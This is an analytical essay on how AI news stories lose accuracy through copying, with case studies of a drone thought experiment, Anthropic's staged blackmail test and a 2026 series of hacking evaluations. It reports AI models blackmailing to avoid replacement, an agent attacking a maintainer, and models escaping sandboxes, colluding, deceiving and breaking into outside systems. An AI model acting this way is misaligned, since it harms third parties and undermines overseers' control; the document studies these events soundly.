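*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, a 1992 paper by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, shows how reasonable people can end up copying one another's mistakes. In the paper's model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has some private evidence, which is right more often than wrong, and can see what earlier people chose but not the evidence they had.

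In a simple model of an information cascade, editors decide one after another whether to run a story, and each can see the earlier decisions. The first has only her own evidence and follows it. The second makes the same choice if his evidence agrees with hers, and tosses a coin if it conflicts. If both run the story, a third editor who doubts it sees two apparent votes in favour against his one, so he runs it too. He would have run it whatever his own evidence was, so his choice adds no information and the fourth editor is in the same position. Every later editor also runs the story, and any doubts they have never become public.

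Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false, and each editor's evidence is right three times in four. The first two editors both make the right choice with probability 21/32 and both make the wrong one with probability 5/32. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts afresh. The cascade therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 5/26, or about 19%, however many editors join it. If a hundred editors pooled their evidence instead, they would almost never be wrong.

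Cascades in the model are fragile because everyone can work out that they rest on little evidence. One new public fact, such as a company releasing its logs, can change what the next person chooses. In news, however, the articles already online stay there. The model also overstates how much newsrooms check, because it assumes that everyone looks at some evidence, and an outlet that automatically posts agency copy looks at none.

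### Do readers discount copies?

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, had 240 Americans read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one article on each side. The other two groups each read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The four optimistic articles cited four different experts in one group and the same expert in the other. Participants then rated their agreement with the optimistic view from 0 to 100.

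Citing four different experts raised agreement by 15 points over the group that read one article on each side, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The 2-point difference was not significant, even though participants remembered well which experts they had read about. In another experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources would be more believable. Among them, citing four experts raised agreement by 20 points and repeating one expert raised it by 14. That difference was not significant either, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

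People were much better at discounting copies when the claim was about something anyone could have seen. When the articles were about a bear on a school campus, four students who reported seeing it raised belief by 23 points, while one student cited four times raised it by only 4. Some AI claims, such as whether a model got into a company's server, are similar to the bear sighting. Whether the model meant to deceive anyone is more like the claim about the Japanese economy, because people can't observe it directly.

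Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found a similar effect with opinions. In six experiments, hearing one group member repeat a view made it seem widely shared, even to people who knew that only one person had expressed it.

Later studies suggest that readers are somewhat better at telling repetition from independent evidence than earlier work implied. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) state their finding in their title, *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten mock social media posts, each from a different news account, citing experts in favour of genetically modified crops. After four favourable posts, people were about equally confident whether the posts cited one expert or several. With more posts, their confidence levelled off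 if the posts all cited the same expert and kept rising if they cited different ones. A second experiment with experts who opposed the crops gave much the same result.

People vary a lot in how they weigh agreement. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real-world claims, and most were insensitive to whether the people who agreed had used the same sources. Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23% consistently gave more weight to independent agreement.

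Researchers have also asked why people treat copies as evidence. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes a study of whether people assume that different sources share data or methods. Participants in this line of research often thought that an expert cited in many articles must be especially credible. This belief has some basis, since journalists may choose good experts, but it assumes that the outlets did some checking.

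Participants in most of these experiments could see the expert's name on every article or post. Newspaper readers usually can't see the source of a copied story, since French outlets named the competitor they had copied only 3.4% of the time. So they probably discount copies less than the experiments suggest.

### Machine-written copies

Software has removed most of the remaining cost of rewriting. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites and sells the data to advertisers, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026. These sites publish a substantial amount of AI-written text without saying so and look as though people write them. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026), NewsGuard's public tracker, also requires strong evidence that humans do little to oversee the site.

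NewsGuard puts growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month. A full year at that rate would add at least 3,600 sites, more than the total, so either the growth is very recent or new detection software is finding older sites.

The real number is much higher than 3,006. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that Jean-Marc Manach has found more than 15,000 fake AI news sites in French alone, while NewsGuard's list covers 16 languages. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites. Many of the articles are translations or paraphrases of real journalists' work, published for advertising money. Thousands of apparently separate sites may therefore add no new reporting.

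Established newspapers use AI too. In a 2025 study, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Jenna Russell and colleagues ran 186,000 articles from about 1,500 American newspapers through a detector. They estimated that AI had written all or part of about 9% of the articles, with higher rates in small local papers and on some topics, including technology. Of 100 flagged articles they read closely, only five disclosed the use of AI. Pangram Labs supplies both this detector and NewsGuard's, so any flaw in it would affect both counts.

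These counts don't measure how often AI-written news is wrong. The best evidence on errors comes from tests of AI assistants. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to news questions in 14 languages.

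They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Library Learning Space reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

The full title of beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* adds "45% of the Time", which many readers will take to mean that 45% of answers were false, but less than half that share had major inaccuracies. The results were somewhat better than in a BBC test earlier in 2025, and AI companies have since released much stronger models, so the error rates are probably lower now. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

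Sourcing errors matter here because they hide where a story came from. EBU and BBC journalists compiled a list of mistakes that AI assistants make, including crediting the wrong outlet for syndicated content. Assistants may also rely on sites that do no reporting. Huo found that ChatGPT drew on websites of unknown origin that posed as local news in key US House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. An answer that cites three outlets may therefore rest on one report or, in a case like this, on none that anyone can trace.

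### Counting origins

NewsGuard's figure of 3,006 sites can be traced through later reports. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reported it from the company's announcement. Four days after the announcement, *Number of AI spam websites is growing fast* (2026), published by the Kazakhstan news site El.kz, credited The Decoder and repeated its text almost word for word, but left NewsGuard and Pangram Labs out of the opening sentence. In May, Playwire's *AI Content Farms Are Growing Fast. Here's What Publishers & Advertisers Risk* (2026) still gave the total as 3,006, although two more months at the growth rate NewsGuard gave would have taken it past 3,600.

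All three copies got the number right. But someone who found the announcement and the copies would have had four pages from a single source, a company that sells the list. Manach's count is a second source, and it adds far more evidence than any number of further copies could.

The arithmetic supports judging an AI story by the number of origins behind it, not the number of articles. An origin is somebody who ran the test, saw the logs or questioned a witness. Readers can find the origins by following each article's links and credits, and all the articles that lead to the same origin should count as a single report. An article that names no source and shows no sign of its own checking should count as a copy.

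## What was lost between source and headline in three well-known AI stories?

Counting a story's original sources protects a reader only if those sources are right. In June 2023, news sites around the world reported that an AI-controlled drone had turned on its human operator in an American military simulation. The story came from one US Air Force colonel, who soon said that he had misspoken. Two later stories, about a model that threatened to blackmail an engineer and an AI agent that attacked a programmer, began with careful first-hand accounts. Most of the distortion in those stories came in later retellings.

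### The drone that turned on its operator

On May 23 and 24, 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for the aerospace industry, held a conference on air combat in London. One speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Reporters worked from the society's own write-up, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. It is a half-hour read that covers Hamilton in a few paragraphs near the end, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

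In Hamilton's story, a drone's job was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone learned by earning points for each site it destroyed, so it missed out on points whenever the operator refused a strike. Suppose, for illustration, that each site is worth 10 points and the operator refuses four strikes out of ten. An obedient drone scores 60, while one that kills the operator and then destroys all ten sites scores 100. In the story, the trainers responded by deducting points for killing the operator. If they deducted 50, that strategy would score 50, which is less than obeying. But the drone could still score 100 by destroying the tower that carried the operator's orders, and Hamilton said it did this next.

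Robinson and Bridgewater reported this as something that had happened. They described "one simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", so a journalist who checked a draft against their write-up would have found no error. Catching the mistake required asking someone with direct knowledge or noticing that the story didn't quite make sense.

At least one reporter saw problems with the story. In The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, he asked how a drone that needed a human's approval for lethal strikes could have attacked its operator without it. He also asked why the trainers had relied on penalty points when they could have made it impossible for the drone to hit its own side. Another problem is that a drone can learn to destroy a tower in a simulator only if somebody has made the tower destructible and made its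 destruction cut off the operator's orders. The War Zone nevertheless first ran the story as an account of a real test.

The story spread quickly on the evening of Thursday, June 1. Vice's headline was "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test", and according to Channel 4 the article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. All three headlines included "simulation" or "simulated", so they were faithful to the society's write-up.

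Defense News contacted Hamilton's Air Force test wing that Thursday and learned that he was unavailable, according to Air Force Times. The War Zone contacted the wing too and published without a reply. Waiting would have done little harm, because the conference had ended eight days earlier and only competition from other outlets pressed anyone to publish that night. Consulting experts would also have helped. A BBC reporter spent several hours on the phone to experts in defence and AI for *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, and all of them were very sceptical of the claim. One thought that it lacked "important context".

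Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told Insider that the service had run no such simulations and that Hamilton's comments "were meant to be anecdotal". The society then added a notice to its write-up on Friday, June 2, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the scenario was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", he said, in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

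The Air Force's denial is open to question. The War Zone pointed out that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at a base in Florida. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) notes that the fact-checkers could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run or find out where the thought experiment came from. But Hamilton was the only person who had described the simulation, and after he withdrew his account, possibly under pressure from his employer, no evidence remained that the simulation had taken place.

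### What happened to the drone story's copies

The society corrected its write-up within about a day of the first headlines. A copy that a reader saved on Readwise, a service for storing articles, still has the original text without the correction. News outlets varied much more.

The Irish Times (2023) printed the Guardian's version, which opens with "a virtual test staged by the US military" and doesn't mention the Air Force's denial until the eighth paragraph. The editors evidently had the denial before they published and left the opening unchanged. DP Tribune, a syndicated business page, carries Fox's text with no denial. The War Zone replaced its headline and put a prominent update in the second paragraph, but its first sentence still describes the simulated test, and the web address still includes the words "went full terminator".

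Some copies also added details. In The Western Journal's *Skynet*, the AI "drove the vehicle to kill him", although Robinson and Bridgewater never described how the drone attacked. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* describes one test as "several simulations", though it gives the Air Force's denial immediately afterwards.

The worst headline is probably TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, which would lead someone who read nothing else to conclude that a person had died. The line below it makes clear that the killing was simulated, and the article quotes Stefanek's denial, so the writer knew that the Air Force disputed even the simulation. The headline was still up in May 2026. Analytics Drift's *AI-controlled US Air Force Drone Kills Its Operator During Simulated Test*, whose headline and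 opening treat the test as real, was still online in October 2025.

The claim appeared on social media without any source. Tuquero (2023), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, traced an Instagram video in which a YouTube commentator described a drone killing its operators in Air Force training. PolitiFact rated the claim false on June 5, four days after the Vice story.

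Writers who came to the story later mostly got it right. In an investigation for the War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, Stratton and Kehrt described the scenario as Hamilton had told it, the Air Force's denial, and Hamilton's view that the outcome was plausible anyway. In a 2023 article reproduced on the Lifeboat Foundation's page *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, Hamilton only "seemed to describe" a simulation. These writers had months to work, and by then the correction was easy to find. The early pages stayed wrong because their publishers had moved on and did not update them.

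Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the retractions came quickly but still too late. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn*, he says the story confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, and that after the retraction they simply decided it could have happened. This is one well-placed person's untested impression, though it fits what psychologists have found about false bad news.

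Correcting the story can also mislead people if they conclude only that somebody made up the danger. Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop that learning systems often do surprising things. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before it would have lost. Such programs usually take their instructions too literally, he said, and don't work out that a human is in their way. Shanahan went further and doubted that the drone scenario could have happened as Hamilton described it, partly because he thought the Pentagon's review process would have caught it. Hamilton called it plausible. The Air Force's denial doesn't resolve their disagreement over whether a system that chases points would ever discover that its operator was lowering its score, and whether anyone would field one that had.

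### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

The blackmail story had a much sounder basis, an experiment that Anthropic ran and described in the "Opportunistic blackmail" section of the Claude Opus 4 system card. That section includes the invented company, the emails about a replacement and the engineer's affair, along with three details that are crucial to interpreting the result.

One lost detail is that the testers told Claude Opus 4 to consider "the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals", which nudged it to think about its own future. Another is that when the model had other ways to argue for its survival, it strongly preferred honest ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The testers wanted to know whether it would ever do something worse, so they left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement.

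Anthropic ran some versions of the scenario in which the emails implied that the replacement system shared the model's values, and others in which they implied that it did not. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail more often when the values differed. The famous 84% figure is how often it attempted blackmail when the replacement shared its values and was more capable, which gave it less reason to object.

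The 84% rate applies only when all of those conditions hold. Suppose one AI assistant in a million (an invented number) ever learns a damaging secret about the person about to switch it off, and has a similar prompt and no other way to object. At that rate, there would be fewer than one blackmail attempt per million assistants, but still about 840 among a billion. The result is worth knowing about, but it is very far from a forecast that any particular user will be blackmailed.

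The first reports handled this fairly well. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentions "fictional emails" and reports that the model did not begin with blackmail. Fortune (2025) described a "pretend company" and a fictional scenario. Its reporter called the test "highly contrived" and explained that the testers had denied the model ethical options, but Fortune still presented the result as evidence of what the model could do. Readers of either article would have known that no real engineer received a threat. Axios made one small error when it said the emails were about the model's "creators", since the model in the scenario was an office assistant at an invented firm.

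That slip became a larger error elsewhere. In IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*, the model reportedly threatened "engineers who tried to deactivate it" and tried to manipulate or blackmail "team members discussing its removal". The article does mention safety testing, but most readers would picture Anthropic's staff opening threatening emails. Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* makes the reader the target, although the article correctly describes the fictional company. The headline predicts what the model will do in ordinary use, and a staged test can't support that prediction.

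The 84% figure lost its conditions in similar ways. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* includes the number and the word "rollouts", which few of its readers will know, but doesn't describe the set-up. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, itself a rewrite of others' material, takes two or three sentences to quote the instruction and explain which version of the test produced the 84%.

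Even careful writers can drop a condition. Willison quoted the card at length on his blog when it came out. A month later he quoted the blackmail passage again and, for brevity, replaced the sentence about the instruction with an ellipsis. Anyone who saw only the shorter quotation would have thought that the model had started worrying about its future without any prompting. Many people later retold the test, including US Representative Neal Dunn, and each of them had to decide whether to include the set-up.

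At least one copy made the opposite error. Glitchwire told its readers that the behavior was confined to artificial situations in which the model was "instructed to prioritize its survival". The testers actually asked the model to think about its goals, and it treated its own survival as worth blackmailing a person for. One can fairly object that the instruction pushed the model in that direction, but it didn't order the model to protect itself. If it had, the blackmail would have been a crude form of obedience and a much less interesting finding. Glitchwire's own article quotes the real wording a few lines earlier.

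### The 96% figure, and the charge of publicity

In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. Willison points out in *Agentic Misalignment* that the company stressed the problem was not unique to its own models. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs in one of these scenarios. People now often quote this figure interchangeably with the earlier 84%, but the two come from different experiments, with different emails and instructions. Both experiments tested the same model, so the higher rate does not mean the model got worse within a month. If anything, the gap shows how much the rate depends on how testers write the scenario.

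Some critics have dismissed the whole episode as publicity, and the charge has some basis. A model that schemes sounds clever, and Anthropic released the card on the day it launched the product. Axios reported in the same article that the company considered the new model so powerful that, for the first time, it had assigned a model to the third of its four risk levels. Giving reporters a ready-made drama is also a textbook information subsidy. The follow-up study was convenient for Anthropic too, since it spread the embarrassment to its competitors.

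The counterargument is that outsiders can know what companies' models do only if the companies run such tests and publish the results. Goldman made a similar argument in Fortune, and the magazine also reported that Anthropic had published a full safety report at launch when some other leading companies had not.

This reply is the stronger of the two arguments because it holds even if the charge is true. A company can enjoy the attention and still have found something the public ought to know. The useful question is whether outsiders can rerun the test and get a similar result, because a mere publicity stunt would fail that check. Treating every disclosure as a stunt or a scandal also does harm, because a company that expects a week of blackmail headlines can avoid them by testing less or publishing less.

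In May 2026 Anthropic traced the behavior to fiction about evil AI in its models' training text. A year earlier, in a system card passage that Willison quotes, testers had already reported that an early version of the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because its training text included published transcripts from the company's own research on deception. Anthropic's explanation is convenient for Anthropic, but the behavior was still real. After a year of retelling, one machine-written page about the announcement falsely stated that users had reported the blackmail. The only target was a character the testers had invented for a staged test.

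### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Reporters could check the Shambaugh story more easily than the other two. The agent's post and the record of the rejected code were public, and Shambaugh was writing his own account as events unfolded. But nobody could tell from outside who or what had decided to attack him.

Some people suspected a hoax in which a human posed as a bot. Matt, in *Misaligned PRs*, mentioned that worry and concluded that, from the outside, this did look like a real autonomous bot, which had later apologised. Shambaugh leaned the same way because of the 59 hours of continuous activity, but left open whether the operator had ordered the post. That was the evidence in the first week, yet *AI Agent Publishes Hit Piece on matplotlib Maintainer After PR Rejection* already stated as fact that the agent had written and published the attack "autonomously".

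Then the operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's follow-up post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh noted that the operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

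This makes "autonomous" too imprecise. A person chose the agent's purpose, gave it accounts to use, and left it running after it had attacked somebody. Whether that person also contributed to the post is a separate question. The main evidence is the activity log and the account of the operator, who is anonymous and has good reason to minimise their part. The phrase "social experiment" is also misleading if it suggests a staged test, because Shambaugh was a real target and nobody had asked him to take part.

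Later retellings tend to leave out the operator. The trade magazine Actuarial Review describes an AI agent that wrote a hit piece "as retribution" for a declined change, which attributes a motive and the responsibility to the software. Figures changed too, as when *When Bots Byte Back*, a newsletter essay, turned Shambaugh's figure of about 130 million matplotlib downloads a month into 130 million developers. Automated systems download such libraries repeatedly, so far fewer people must use it.

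The invented quotations in Ars Technica were a different sort of loss. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotes, and that it made up plausible ones when it couldn't open his blog. The blog blocks AI agents, and he had spent part of the previous day trying and failing to turn the block off. One invented quotation attributes to him a sensible warning that false content "can become part of a persistent public record".

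Ars Technica's response was far more thorough than the response to almost any flawed story in Maier's study. But withdrawing the article also removed its true parts, which helps explain why some readers came to doubt the attack itself.

### Which errors made AI seem more dangerous

The table sorts the losses by kind. "More" and "less" show whether an error made AI seem more or less dangerous than the evidence warranted.

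| What was lost | Drone | Blackmail test | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | A thought experiment became a simulation and, in one headline, a killing (more) | A staged test became a threat to users (more) | Some readers took a real attack for a doubtful one (less) |
| Conditions | None to lose, since nobody ran a test | The 84% appeared without its set-up (more); one copy added an order to survive (less) | The operator's set-up dropped out (more) |
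| Who acted | An officer telling a story became researchers training a drone (more) | An invented engineer became Anthropic's staff (more) | The agent acted alone, as plain fact (more); a human was posing as a bot (less) |
| Quotations | Accurate, but the speaker had misspoken (more) | Accurate, with a condition cut from one (more) | An AI tool invented them (neither in itself; less once the article was withdrawn) |

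Most of the errors made AI seem more dangerous, partly because of how these stories became well known. Frightening claims spread before anyone checks them, while readers have little reason to share a report that wrongly plays down a danger, and fact-checkers have little reason to look at it. Three famous scares are therefore a poor sample for judging which way AI coverage errs overall. They are better evidence of which details get lost first. In the blackmail and Shambaugh stories, those were usually about the people involved, the testers who wrote the emails and the operator who left the agent running.

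## How accurate was the coverage when AI models broke into real systems in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute each disclosed or confirmed that AI models had attacked outside organisations or people during tests of their hacking ability. These targets were real, unlike the fictional victim in the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test. Reporters mostly got the central fact of the attacks right, but they were less reliable about how the models had reached the internet. Some of the companies' own first accounts were also wrong.

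Many of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using it for hacking. They rely on the test environment to keep the model away from everyone else's computers.

### What happened in each case

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it did not know which model was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the announcement four days later and attributed the claims to the company, which was sensible because nobody else had confirmed them. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that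 its own models had broken in while looking for the answers to an internal hacking test called ExploitGym.

Anthropic responded by searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, describes three incidents in six runs. Anthropic added a fourth incident on September 9. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had meanwhile noticed unusual traffic leaving its own systems. It published its *Incident Report* on August 4.

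The table compares these cases and also draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (published August 26, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the models got online | They escaped the sandbox by defeating its barriers | Through a connection left open by mistake | Through a connection that the testers provided on purpose |
| What the testers had told them | To solve very hard hacking tasks | That the exercise was a simulation without internet access, with no list of systems that were off limits | To solve a hacking challenge, with no instruction to leave outsiders alone; in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible |
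| Which safeguards were off | Filters against dangerous hacking, and monitoring of the models' reasoning | Filters against misuse, and the usual monitoring | The developers' filters against hacking |
| What harm followed | The models got into Hugging Face's servers, some private data and internal credentials, and took control of an OpenAI research cluster | The models broke into outside organisations, downloaded user data and deleted a user account; malicious software ran on 15 outside systems | AISI found no resulting harm, though one model tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer |

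Anthropic's first search found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122. Neither figure is a rate for AI models in general. Anthropic's total presumably includes many runs in which the model had no reason to look outside the exercise, whereas AISI gave every run a connection and a hard task. AISI's results also varied sharply by model, with unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

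In September, Google confirmed to reporters that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during an exercise by Irregular, the security firm that also built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents. Senjo (2026), in *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*, reports that Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, and that Google maintained the model stopped each time it recognised a real company. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that someone had apparently configured the test improperly, so Gemini used an open connection and did not escape. Senjo adds that Meta had disclosed a similar breach in an evaluation involving Irregular. These reports omit what the testers had told Gemini about internet access and which safeguards were off, both of which matter for judging its behavior.

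### How the first accounts changed

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models' written reasoning kept describing real systems as part of it. In September the company withdrew that judgement and attributed the attacks to the models' biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could do harm).

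The main evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious software. Researchers took the information the model had received during the incident and showed it, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to the attack, adding stronger evidence that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the added evidence, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. It abandoned that route only when a message explicitly said that the system was live on the public internet.

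Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, its rate of contact with the target fell from about 69% to 23%.

In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from a third model, an internal research model that stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. In September's replays of that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

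These replays can't perfectly recreate the original tests, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders whose work it could not check in full. The company found no sign that the models had hidden their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. Both of its explanations can be partly right, since the configuration mistake explains why the models could reach real systems and the faulty reasoning explains why they kept attacking them.

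A careful reader could have doubted the July conclusion at the time, because the same post reported that Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and that this did not lead it to stop in any of them.

Reports that repeat Anthropic's July account now understate the problem. On August 3, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) accurately reported that the company blamed misconfigured test environments. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-generated summary from September 1, gives the same cause and says the breaches began in April. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had occurred in January, and changed its explanation of the cause. An editor checking either text when it appeared would have found no error about the cause.

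Coverage of the September report varied in emphasis. Infosecurity Magazine opened with the discovery of a fourth incident, although Anthropic considered it no more severe than the others. The changed judgement was more newsworthy, but an extra incident is easier to put in a headline. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) gave the flawed reasoning due prominence, but it attributed the misconfiguration to the testing partner alone, whereas Anthropic's July post had described a misunderstanding between the two companies.

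OpenAI's account changed too. In July, it described the models as narrowly focused on solving the test and credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The August report revealed that staff had seen models gain forbidden internet access as early as late May, seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI had not run its monitoring software on these tests. It estimated that the improved version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

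The August report also made the models' behavior look stranger. Copies of the models that should have worked separately had found a way to exchange messages and divide up the work. Most already had the correct answers but kept going because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had found those answers. The later attacks therefore gained them nothing on the test. Some copies refused to join in. Reporters had none of this information in July, when the event looked like a single escape by models that wanted to cheat.

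In its first statement, OpenAI called one of the models "pre-release", which suggests that it planned to release it. A week later, the company added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

### "Escaped", "broke out" and "rogue"

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) was right to say that the models "escaped" and "broke free", since both descriptions match OpenAI's statement.

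Other reporters then applied the same vocabulary to Anthropic. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic "has said" its models "broke out of what was supposed to be an isolated testing environment". Anthropic had written nearly the opposite, that none of its models had deliberately tried to escape and that they had reached the internet through an open path. Nolan also presented Anthropic as the second company that month to disclose such hacks. The two companies did disclose similar results, but only OpenAI's models had defeated a barrier.

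The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) covered the same news on the same day without this mistake. It reported that OpenAI's system found a way to break out and that Anthropic's systems hacked three companies, a distinction that took no extra space.

Even link blogs that sent readers to the primary documents tended to merge the events. Willison (2026) introduced Anthropic's report with "It happened again!" and called its incidents "similar (albeit less impressive)". A week later, Willison used nearly the same opening for AISI's report. This wording grouped together an escape, a connection left open by mistake and a connection provided on purpose. AISI had anticipated the confusion and stated that its case did not involve a model escaping its sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also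 distinguished the events, noting that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

The phrase "broke out" made Anthropic's models seem more capable than the incidents had shown, because an escape is evidence of a model's abilities. The worrying thing was that the models kept attacking despite plenty of signs that the targets were real. A reader who learned that "escaped" was wrong might reasonably, but mistakenly, conclude that the incidents were just configuration errors.

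The line between the two is also less clear than the companies implied in their July statements. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "quickly exited its intended environment". An ordinary reader might well call that an escape, so it would be unfair to treat Nolan's phrase as an invention.

The word "rogue" is harder to judge. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle compiled from AP, AFP and Reuters copy, opens with the claim that OpenAI "said" its models "went rogue". But "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's statement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the event "a significant security incident". A reporter may choose a stronger word than a company does, but shouldn't attribute that word to the company.

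The word "rogue" exaggerated what people knew in July. It suggests that the models had turned against their makers, but they were trying to pass a test their makers had set. The word fits the August report better, because some of the models had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and information that might be useful to the group. Both reports support the plainer statement that the models did harmful things nobody had told them to do.

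The security writer Bruce Schneier uses "rogue" in the title of *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), then calls the conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. That phrase suits the AISI case well, since the institute concluded that the model used deception to complete its task. It is less useful in a headline, because few readers would know what it meant.

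### How Google's first became everyone's first

The Wall Street Journal broke the Google story on Friday, September 18. The web address of its article, which Kerns links to, includes the words "first known breakout by Google's AI". The phrase correctly limited "first" to Google, since other companies had already disclosed such incidents, but it wrongly called an open connection a breakout.

The Indian news agency ANI rewrote the Journal's report, and the news site Rediff published that version on September 20. Senjo, who edited it, ran it under a headline about the "first known AI 'breakout'". The headline left out "by Google's", so it meant that no AI had done this before, although an AI had done so at least two months earlier. The article's first paragraphs mention the earlier breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so anyone who compared them with the headline would have caught the mistake.

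The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, had cut the same words from its headline a day earlier, in *Google's Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known AI breakout* (2026). The article's text makes the narrower and correct claim that this was the first such act by Gemini. The two outlets may have worked from the same shortened version, or their editors may each have wanted a shorter headline.

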